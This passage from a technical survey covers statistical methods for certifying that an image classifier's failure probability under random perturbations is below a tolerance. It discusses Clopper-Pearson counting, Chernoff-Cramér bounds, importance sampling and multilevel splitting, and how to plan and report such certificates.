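When $k = 0$, $D(0,p) = -\log(1-p)$, so the bound is $(1-p)^n$ and the limit equals the Clopper-Pearson limit. Otherwise, the relative-entropy limit is slightly looser. For five failures in 10,000 draws and $\alpha = 0.001$, the Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.00164 and the relative-entropy limit is 0.00184, about 12% higher. Software computes the Clopper-Pearson limit instantly, so the relative-entropy form is mainly useful in proofs and sample-size formulas.

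Hoeffding's inequality is much worse than Clopper-Pearson for rare failures. Under it, the probability that the observed failure rate falls short of $p$ by $h$ or more is at most $e^{-2nh^2}$. Certifying $10^{-4}$ from a sample without failures requires $h = 10^{-4}$, which takes 345 million draws at $\alpha = 0.001$, 5,000 times as many as Clopper-Pearson needs. The bound is loose because it must also hold for a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whose variance is 1/4. When failures have probability $10^{-4}$, the variance is only about $10^{-4}$, so the observed rate varies far less than the bound allows.

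### What CC-Cert gains over counting

Pautov and colleagues compared CC-Cert with Clopper-Pearson on randomly rotated MNIST digits. They plotted the share of images each method certified against the number of samples. CC-Cert reached a better bound with fewer samples, which they attribute to its use of the distribution of $Z$.

Suppose two images with $d = 0.25$ each keep their predicted class under 6,000 rotations, and the largest $Z$ is 0.05 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Counting failures gives both images the same limit on $p$, but most people would trust the classifier more on the first image because its largest $Z$ is further below $d$. CC-Cert gives the first image a smaller limit by assuming that $C_v$ is about 1, which is false at the best temperature for a strict certificate.

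The comparison also scores each method by how many certificates it issues, whether or not they are true, so a procedure that certified everything would score highest. Clopper-Pearson issues none at $10^{-4}$ after 6,000 draws because that is too few to support one at a reasonable $\alpha$. The sample sizes are also not quite comparable, because $n$ is the total number of draws for Clopper-Pearson but only the number in each of the 30 averages for CC-Cert. A fairer test would use networks with known failure probabilities and compare the methods at the same rate of false certificates.

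### Tests that stop early

A fixed sample size wastes draws when the answer is obvious after a few. This matters most when each draw takes a lot of computation, as in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019). A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Each draw of the weights gives an ordinary network, and a verifier then checks whether any input in a given set changes that network's prediction. The probability is therefore over the weights, while the check covers the worst case over the inputs, but the probability is still estimated by counting.

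Cardelli and colleagues guarantee that the estimate differs from the true probability by more than $\theta$ with probability at most $\gamma$. For $\theta = \gamma = 0.075$, Hoeffding's inequality requires 292 draws. To reduce this number, they compute a confidence interval for the probability after every draw and use it in a bound by Massart, which needs fewer draws when the probability is near 0 or 1. They stop once they have made the smaller of the numbers of draws required by the two bounds. If the interval lies entirely below 0.1, they need at most 171 draws. The saving is worthwhile because each draw involves solving a verification problem, and checking one image took 120 seconds on average.

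For rare failures, Massart's bound would require far fewer draws than Hoeffding's. With $\theta = 5 \times 10^{-5}$, an interval that ends at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and $\gamma = 0.001$ (half of it reserved for the interval), Massart's requires about 440,000 draws and Hoeffding's 1.5 billion. However, the algorithm recomputes an ordinary confidence interval after every draw without a correction, and such an interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. The real error rate could therefore be somewhat higher than $\gamma$.

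*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests whether $p$ is below a threshold $\theta$ without estimating $p$ precisely. The user also sets a gap $\eta$ and an error rate $\delta$. PROVERO returns "Yes" if $p \le \theta$ and "No" if $p > \theta + \eta$, in each case with probability at least $1-\delta$. Between the two values either answer is acceptable, so a "Yes" certifies only that $p \le \theta + \eta$. The method needs independent samples and the network's outputs, but not its weights.

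Baluta and colleagues motivate PROVERO by the number of samples that plain estimation needs. For $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, their formula requires over 55 million draws, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a network that takes 70.9 milliseconds per image. Part of this number is due to a loose constant, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 9.2 million draws. Far fewer are enough when $p$ is far from the threshold, as it is for most networks. If a network never fails, 44 draws show that $p$ is at most 0.101 at an error rate of 0.01, and if it fails half the time, about ten draws show that $p$ exceeds 0.1. PROVERO exploits this by varying the parameters of its Chernoff bounds during the test, and Baluta and colleagues report that it handles large networks within an hour.

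The paper's lemma bounds the probability that the observed failure rate over $N$ draws exceeds $p$ by $\eta$. It gives the bound as $e^{-N\eta^2/(3p)}$ for any $\eta$ below 1, but this holds only if $\eta$ is at most $p$. With $p = 10^{-6}$, $\eta = 0.01$ and 100 draws, the formula gives $e^{-3333}$, but the true probability is that of at least two failures, about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. The error affects the bound on how often a good network gets a "No". The bound in the other direction, which protects against false certificates, is correct.

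Early stopping can't issue a strict certificate with fewer draws than counting needs. Even if the classifier never fails, certifying $p \le 10^{-4}$ at $\alpha = 0.001$ still takes 69,075 draws. Early stopping saves draws by rejecting bad images early and by not estimating $p$ more precisely than the decision requires.

### The smallest sampled margin

Anderson and Sojoudi arrive at a certificate through optimisation. They look for the largest number $r$ such that the margin over a rival class is at least $r$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$. This is hard to solve directly, so they replace the probability with a requirement on samples:

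$$\text{maximise } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_j(X_i) \ge r \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $X_i$ is the $i$-th perturbed input and $m_j$ the margin over rival class $j$. This is a linear program in one variable, and its solution $\hat{r}$ is simply the smallest sampled margin. If $\hat{r}$ is not negative and

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + 1\right),$$

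the probability that the rival outscores the correct class is at most $\varepsilon$, with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, $N$ is 158,156.

If $\hat{r}$ is non-negative, no draw was a failure, so this is a zero-failure count with 2.3 times as many draws as necessary. The excess comes from using a general theorem for problems with many variables, but this problem has only one, so a direct argument works. The smallest of $N$ margins is too high only if every draw misses the lowest part of the margin's distribution, which has probability $\varepsilon$. The probability that all $N$ draws miss it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so 69,075 draws are enough here too. The result is also stronger than a count's, because all but a share $\varepsilon$ of perturbations leave a margin of at least $\hat{r}$. A user can report $\hat{r}$ as a measure of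 how comfortably the image passed.

Anderson and Sojoudi searched for the largest noise level they could certify by repeating the test at different radii, halving the search range each time. On ReLU networks for MNIST, their radii were between 620% and 4,300% larger than PROVEN's, with the biggest gains on the larger and deeper networks. The two methods' radii were much closer on linear classifiers, which supports their explanation that most of PROVEN's looseness comes from its linear bounds. These larger radii come with a nonzero $\alpha$, here $10^{-5}$ per test, and a tolerance no stricter than 0.001 in these experiments. A ten-step search has an overall error rate of at most $10^{-4}$.

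Anderson and Sojoudi also give a more general version, which finds a region that contains the network's output with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The 1 in the formula for $N$ becomes the number of parameters that describe the region. A ball in a ten-class output space has 11 parameters (ten for the centre and one for the radius), which raises the requirement in the example to 358,156 draws. They warn against finding the smallest region first and checking its safety afterwards. In one of their examples, the network is always safe, but the smallest ball around the sampled outputs extends into the unsafe area. Optimising for size and safety together produces a larger ball that lies entirely within the safe area.

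### Importance sampling

At a tolerance of $10^{-10}$, counting would take 69 billion draws. Importance sampling reduces the work by drawing from a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common. Let $f$ be the density of the perturbation distribution and $g$ that of the proposal. Each failure then counts with weight $f/g$, which undoes the change on average:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(\theta_i)}{g(\theta_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure at } \theta_i\}, \qquad \theta_i \text{ drawn from } g.$$

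Suppose the rotated photograph fails only between 9.998° and 10°, so $p = 10^{-4}$. The user suspects large angles and draws half the sample from between 9.9° and 10° and the other half from the full range. About 1% of the draws are failures, each with a weight of about 0.01. 10,000 draws give about 100 failures and an estimate with a relative standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would produce one failure on average, and none in 37% of runs.

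The best proposal is the perturbation distribution restricted to the failures. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single draw gives the exact answer, but building this proposal requires already knowing $p$. Beh and colleagues point out that if failures have probability $q$ under some other proposal, $n$ draws contain none with probability $(1-q)^n$, and the estimate is then exactly zero. A proposal that makes failures much rarer than they are under the perturbation distribution is therefore worse than ordinary sampling. The proposal must also give positive density to every failure that can occur.

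Suppose the photograph also fails on a band 0.004° wide near -5°, which raises $p$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$. A user who draws only from angles between 9.9° and 10° never samples this band. The estimate converges to $10^{-4}$, a third of the true value, and more draws shrink the error bar without correcting the estimate.

Mixing in the full range makes the estimate correct on average, but a single run can still be too low or too high. With half of the 10,000 draws from the full range, the band near -5° receives one draw on average and none in 37% of runs. In those runs the estimate is again about $10^{-4}$ with an error bar of about 10%. Each draw that lands in the band adds $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to the estimate.

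Methods that learn the proposal from earlier samples carry the same risk. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a two-dimensional example with three failure regions. As the event becomes rarer, an adaptive method can easily miss the third region, give it too little probability in the proposal and return a biased estimate.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies importance sampling to a problem with far more than two dimensions, an MNIST image classifier under Gaussian noise. The method finds the most likely failing noise pattern, removes a half-space around it and repeats the search in the remaining space, so that the proposal distribution can cover every important part of the failure set. The number of such patterns is huge even though the network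 has only two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

A certificate based on importance sampling has to limit the largest weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this for the starting states of a system rather than for image classifiers. Its proposal distribution mixes the original distribution with a learned one concentrated where failures seem likely, which keeps the weights bounded and allows a formal limit on the failure probability. In the rotation example, with half the draws from the full range, no weight exceeds 2. If none of the draws is a failure, certifying $p \le 10^{-4}$ at $\alpha = 0.001$ then takes about 138,000 draws, twice as many as counting, because half of the draws went to a region that turned out to be harmless and only the other half could rule out failures elsewhere.

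### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting finds its way towards the failures without a proposal chosen in advance. It needs a score that shows how close each perturbation is to a failure. Webb and colleagues use the signed margin on the logits with its sign reversed, so a failure is a score of zero or more. With their usual settings, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations and compute their scores.
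2. Set a level that the highest-scoring 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new scores until the level reaches zero.

The random steps in step 4 follow the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which keeps the sample representative of the perturbations above the level. If the perturbation distribution is not uniform, the rule also rejects some steps towards less likely perturbations. Each completed level multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For example, if the algorithm passes three levels and 2,300 of the next 10,000 scores are zero or more, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.23 = 2.3 \times 10^{-4}$. The algorithm stops and returns zero if the running estimate falls below a preset minimum. Without this minimum, it would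 never end for a classifier that cannot fail.

Like CC-Cert, splitting uses the near misses that a failure count leaves out. But it uses them only to guide later sampling, and it still can't return a positive estimate until it has sampled actual failures.

Webb and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Ordinary sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed 8 of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, while splitting took about three seconds. Where ordinary sampling found enough violations for a reliable estimate, the two methods agreed closely.

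Results were similar on larger networks. On MNIST, 250 steps per copy gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10, with about four times as many input values, needed more steps. For a CIFAR-100 network with around two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for ordinary sampling with five million draws, and the two methods' estimates again agreed. This comparison is possible only where failures are common enough for ordinary sampling to find them. At much smaller probabilities, the evidence for the estimates is that repeated runs agreed and that adding steps changed the results little.

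For a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, splitting takes more runs of the network than counting. Moving 10,000 copies by 1,000 steps takes ten million runs, and a probability of $10^{-4}$ requires three such rounds. That makes 30 million runs, compared with 69,075 for a Clopper-Pearson certificate. At $10^{-10}$, splitting takes about 90 million runs and counting takes 69 billion. Shorter chains would reduce the number of runs for splitting but make its estimate less reliable.

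### Why an accurate estimate is not a certificate

The splitting estimate is unbiased if the score has a continuous distribution and each level uses a perfect sample of the perturbations that score above it. Random steps produce such a sample only approximately, and the approximation can be very poor if the failures form separate regions.

Suppose that a classifier's failures fall into two regions. One has probability $10^{-8}$ and lies at the top of a broad slope, where the score rises gradually. The other has probability $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but the score stays low right up to its edge. The 10,000 initial draws miss this second region in 98% of runs. The surviving samples then move up the slope, and since they can't move to low-scoring points, short steps never take them to the second region. The algorithm returns about $10^{-8}$, about 1/200 of the true probability.

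Repeating the whole procedure may not reveal the mistake. Webb and colleagues based their error bars on 30 runs. In this example, there is a 55% chance that all 30 runs would miss the island and give nearly the same wrong answer, with a very small error bar. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss failures that occupy too small a part of the input space. They describe the share of images whose estimate is at the minimum as an upper bound on the share that never fail, but a certificate needs a lower bound.

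Under ideal conditions, splitting would give a certificate with very little computation. If it keeps 100 samples and repeatedly replaces only the lowest-scoring one with a perfect, independent draw from above its score, the number of replacements before every sample is a failure has a Poisson distribution with mean $100\log(1/p)$. For $p = 10^{-4}$ the mean is 921, so a run that takes more than about 1,020 replacements would certify $p \le 10^{-4}$ at $\alpha = 0.001$.

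If each replacement took one run of the network, this would take about one-sixtieth as many runs as counting. The saving depends on the perfect draws, which nobody knows how to produce for a neural network without further assumptions. We can divide the perturbations into 9,999 parts of equal probability, each just above $10^{-4}$. A method that runs the network 1,120 times, however it chooses the perturbations, leaves at least 8,879 of these parts untested, and the classifier could fail throughout any one of them. A perfect draw would have to account for all the untested parts without running the network on them.

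Later work has mostly tried to improve the estimates. *gRoMA* (2023), a tool for measuring a network's global robustness, cites Tit, Furon and Rousset's NeurIPS 2021 paper on the statistical assessment of corruption robustness. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score in subset simulation, the engineering name for this kind of splitting, with a distance computed from a network's internal representation. The user supplies labelled examples of failures and successes, and the method scores a new input by how close its representation is to those of the failures. On MNIST, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a conventional score, whose estimates were systematically too high.

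The same paper estimates how often users get a language model to violate its safety policy when only a small share of them are trying. Its estimates had a mean relative error of 2.6% against the reference probabilities. This agreement is encouraging, but the reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% is a poor measure of the true accuracy.

SCARCE also has a guarantee that holds even if the user stops early, but it only limits overestimation. At an error rate of 5%, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability at any level. This gives a lower bound on the failure probability, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. The guarantee also assumes that the estimates at each level are not too high on average, and a method that missed half of the failures would easily meet that condition. In the language-model experiments, a correction based on labelled data accounts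 for failures that the score misses, but the corrected estimate will still be too low if a type of failure is absent from those data.

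## Planning, running and reporting a certification

A user who needs an upper limit on $p$, rather than an estimate, has to make most decisions before drawing any perturbations. If the sampled results influence those decisions, the stated error rate no longer holds.

### Fixing the claim in advance

The user has to specify the perturbation distribution first, because $p$ is undefined without it. The specification has to record the distribution of the random parameter and how the code applies that parameter to the image. Pautov and colleagues rotate images with bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, and fill the empty areas with zeros. Their rotated photographs therefore have black corners, which a tilted camera would not produce, so a certificate for these rotations doesn't cover camera tilt.

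A claim that gives the exact range of a perturbation parameter can still be ambiguous if it omits the distribution. For blur, the text of the CC-Cert paper gives a maximum squared kernel radius of 9, and the results table gives a maximum radius of 3. These ranges agree, but the probability of a radius above 2 is 56% if the squared radius is uniformly distributed and 33% if the radius is. The paper doesn't specify which distribution the experiments used.

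The tolerance $\varepsilon$ depends on the application. If a camera photographs the same part 2,000 times a day, a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ means about two errors a day. The error rate $\alpha$ depends on how much harm a false certificate would do.

ISO/IEC (2025), a draft from international standards bodies on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, requires developers to set and justify a critical probability before the assessment. The network passes if its probability of violating the robustness property is below that value. But the draft, still listed as under development in June 2026, sets no confidence level or number of draws. A developer could therefore see no failures in 100 draws and compare an estimate of zero with a critical probability of $10^{-3}$, even though 100 draws often contain no failures when the failure rate is 1%.

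*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies the behaviour of controlled systems from sampled runs, also requires the user to fix the event and the stopping rule in advance. The event may depend on the samples only if the analysis covers every event the user could have chosen. A user who tries ten rotation ranges, from ±1° to ±10°, and reports the widest that passes should therefore test each one at level $\alpha/10$.

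### Choosing a method

Of the three options, only a structural bound can cover an attacker who chooses the angle. It is also the main option when $\varepsilon$ is very small, since counting takes 6.9 million draws per image at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\alpha = 10^{-3}$. The user needs the network's weights, and the network must be small enough for the bound to be useful. ISO/IEC (2023), the published companion standard, covers formal methods of this kind. If the structural method estimates its final probabilities by sampling, as Wang and Tsiotras's does, the user also has an $\alpha$ to report.

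An estimated Chernoff-Cramér bound makes sense only if the user can justify a limit on the values of $Z$ that the sample missed. Even then, the user should choose the temperature on a separate pilot sample and check that the largest term doesn't dominate the average. The method saves little computation, since CC-Cert's published settings take 6,000 draws per image and counting takes 6,905 at $\varepsilon = \alpha = 10^{-3}$.

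For a black-box classifier and a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$, counting is usually the best choice.

### A worked plan for one image

When the photograph is rotated by an angle drawn uniformly from [-10°, 10°] and $\varepsilon = \alpha = 10^{-3}$, the tolerance allows failing angles with a total width of up to 0.02°. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, the image is certified if none of 6,905 draws fails, since $0.999^{6905}$ is just below 0.001.

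Like any zero-failure plan, this one rejects many good images. If the classifier fails on angles totaling 0.004°, then $p = 2 \times 10^{-4}$, a fifth of the tolerance, and the image passes only 25% of the time. Allowing one failure in 9,230 draws raises the pass rate to 45% at the same $\alpha$. The table shows how many more draws are needed to pass good images reliably.

| Failures allowed | Draws | Passes if $p = 10^{-4}$ | Passes if $p = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Passes if $p = 5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
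|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,905 | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 1 | 9,230 | 76% | 45% | 6% |
| 2 | 11,230 | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 6 | 18,060 | 99.7% | 93% | 20% |
| 15 | 31,240 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |

A user who can guess $p$ from a pilot sample can work out the number of draws directly. *Get Global Guarantees* gives an approximate formula that sets both error rates, for false certificates and for missed ones, to $\alpha$:

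$$n \approx \left(\frac{z\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} + z\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\varepsilon - p}\right)^2,$$

where $z$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, or 3.09 for $\alpha = 10^{-3}$. For $p = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ the formula gives about 31,200 draws, which agrees with the exact calculation in the last row. The squared gap in the denominator explains why images near the tolerance are so expensive to certify. No sample size helps if $p$ equals $\varepsilon$.

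Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, criticises the habit of fixing $\alpha$ and the number of draws while leaving the rate of missed certificates implicit. He prefers to set both error rates and let the number of draws adapt. This requires a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals, one after each draw, that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all contain the true $p$, so the user can stop sampling at any time.

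One construction uses imaginary bets to test candidate values of $p$. For each candidate, a gambler bets on whether the next draw will be a failure, at odds that are fair if the candidate is correct. In that case, the probability that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The user can therefore reject any candidate for which the money grows that much.

On CIFAR-10, this method took 531 draws on average to decide whether a smoothed classifier was robust within a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. When failures are rare, being able to stop at any time requires more draws. With the same betting rule, an image with no failures needs about 12,200 draws for a certificate at $\varepsilon = \alpha = 10^{-3}$, 76% more than under the fixed plan, but the user can keep sampling after a failure without using any more of $\alpha$.

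The draws must also be independent. If the code applies one random angle to a whole batch of 100 copies, 6,905 runs of the network test only 70 angles, and an image that fails at 1% of angles passes about half the time. Under a fixed plan, the user can stop testing an image once it has more failures than the plan allows, because it can no longer pass.

### Certifying 500 images

With $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ for each image, a test of 500 images that all exceed the tolerance could produce at least one false certificate 39% of the time. To keep the chance of any false certificate at or below 0.05, the user can set $\alpha = 0.05/500 = 10^{-4}$ for each image. A zero-failure plan then takes 9,206 draws per image, or 4.6 million network runs in all, a third more than before. Dividing $\alpha$ is valid even if all the images share the same 9,206 angles, because the probability that at least one of several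 events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

Pautov and colleagues skip this step when they give the error rate for one image, $2^{-30}$, for a claim about almost 60% of their images together. Even if their theorem applied, the joint limit for 500 images would be about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The omission makes little difference at such small values, but at $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ per image the joint limit would be 50%.

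The guarantee from a joint $\alpha$ applies only to the tested images. Suppose 300 of the 500 receive certificates, a certified accuracy of 60%. If the images are a random sample from a larger collection, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of that collection the procedure would certify is 55.6% to 64.3%. More perturbation draws per image would not remove this uncertainty. Narrowing the interval to about ±2 percentage points would take roughly 2,300 images.

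*Get Global Guarantees* shows that if the procedure certifies a share $s$ of the collection, the share of images whose $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$ is at least $(s-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ per image, a certified share of 55.6% gives a lower bound of 55.4%. A user who only wants to report a certified accuracy can therefore keep $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ and save a quarter of the draws. Someone who will rely on every individual certificate needs the joint $\alpha$.

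The paper's matching upper limit, $s/(1-\alpha)$, assumes that the test almost never misses an image with $p \le \varepsilon$. That isn't true here, because an image with $p = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ passes the 9,206-draw plan only 16% of the time. The true share of images with $p \le \varepsilon$ could therefore be well above 64.3%.

Certified accuracy is also a poor guide to average performance. If exactly 60% of images have $p \le 10^{-3}$, the classifier's accuracy over random images and random angles could be anywhere from 59.9% to 99.96%, depending on how often it fails on the other 40%. Testing each of the 500 images at its own random angle would estimate this accuracy directly, with only 500 network runs.

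### What invalidates a certificate

A certificate applies to one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new certificate even if its test accuracy hardly changes. In He and Chen's experiments, training ResNet-18 on additional foggy images raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 93.04% to 93.32%, but the share of images certified rose from 26% to 86%. Pruning can have the opposite effect. Removing the smallest half of the weights from a network for face photographs lowered accuracy only from 82.96% to 82.47%, but the certified share fell from 66% to 54%. Each share comes from running CC-Cert on 100 images, so the drop after pruning could be partly chance.

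**Quantisation.** Storing the weights with fewer bits can change the label near a decision boundary. The ISO/IEC draft recommends a statistical check after any change of arithmetic or software. Certifying the new version directly is better than checking that it agrees with the old one. If the two versions give different labels at a share $\eta$ of the angles, the new failure probability is at most $p + \eta$, where $p$ is the old one. Showing that $\eta \le 10^{-3}$ takes 6,905 draws without a disagreement, each with two runs of the network, and guarantees a failure probability of at most $2 \times 10^{-3}$. Certifying the new version takes half as many runs and guarantees at most $10^{-3}$.

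If the user recorded the smallest signed margin in the original 6,905 draws, at most a share $10^{-3}$ of the angles have a smaller margin, with the same $\alpha$. The certificate therefore still holds if the user can prove that quantisation lowers every margin by less than the recorded minimum. Measuring the change on a few images doesn't prove this.

**Preprocessing.** The failure probability depends on every processing step between the photograph and the label. Resizing by a different rule, or cropping before the rotation instead of after it, changes the classifier even if the network's weights stay the same.

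If the camera mount loosens, the distribution of angles can shift, and the certificate still holds for the old distribution but may not hold for the new one. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to collect representative data regularly during operation and to recheck the system against the original thresholds. To show at $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ that at most 1 in 1,000 angles falls outside the certified range, the user needs 6,905 independent logged angles, all inside the range. The user also has to check whether the angles cluster within it.

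Adding draws until the result looks good raises the error rate. If the user extends the 6,905-draw plan up to five times, each time to the size at which one more failure would be acceptable, the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Starting again with a new random seed also raises it, to almost 1% in the worst case for ten attempts at $\alpha = 10^{-3}$. As Voráček points out, a fixed-size test uses all of $\alpha$ on the first attempt, so the user has to reserve part of it in advance for any second attempt.

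### What to report

For the worked example, it would be enough to report: "When this image is rotated by an angle drawn uniformly from [-10°, 10°], with bilinear interpolation and zero filling, this version of the classifier mislabels it with probability at most $10^{-3}$. We fixed the sample size at 6,905 in advance and observed no failures. If the true probability were higher, the image would pass this test in at most 1 run in 1,000."

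Published claims are often hard to interpret. A caption in the CC-Cert paper describes an image as certified "with probability $1-\varepsilon$", which confuses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ with the confidence. The text also gives 200 draws per average for all experiments, but the brightness illustration uses 20,000.

Readers can check many sampling claims by multiplying the number of draws per image, $N$, by $\varepsilon$. Unless the method makes assumptions about the network, $\alpha$ can't be much below $e^{-N\varepsilon}$. A product of 6.9 can support $\alpha = 10^{-3}$, but a product of 1 supports only about $\alpha = 0.37$. Pautov and colleagues note that a Clopper-Pearson bound of $10^{-4}$ needs at least 10,000 draws, which gives a product of only 1.

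| A report should state | Without it, a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|
| Perturbation distribution, including the code's interpolation and filling rules | which random changes the certificate covers, or whether they resemble those in use |
| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | how often the certified classifier may still fail |
| Error rate $\alpha$, per image or joint | how easily an unsuitable image could have passed |
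| Draws per image, failures allowed and stopping rule | whether the data can support $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, and whether the user stopped at a lucky moment |
| Assumptions on the tail of $Z$ (none for counting) | whether a very small bound comes from the data or from extrapolation |
| How the user chose $t$, for an estimated Chernoff-Cramér bound | whether the bound is small only because the sample missed large values of $Z$ |
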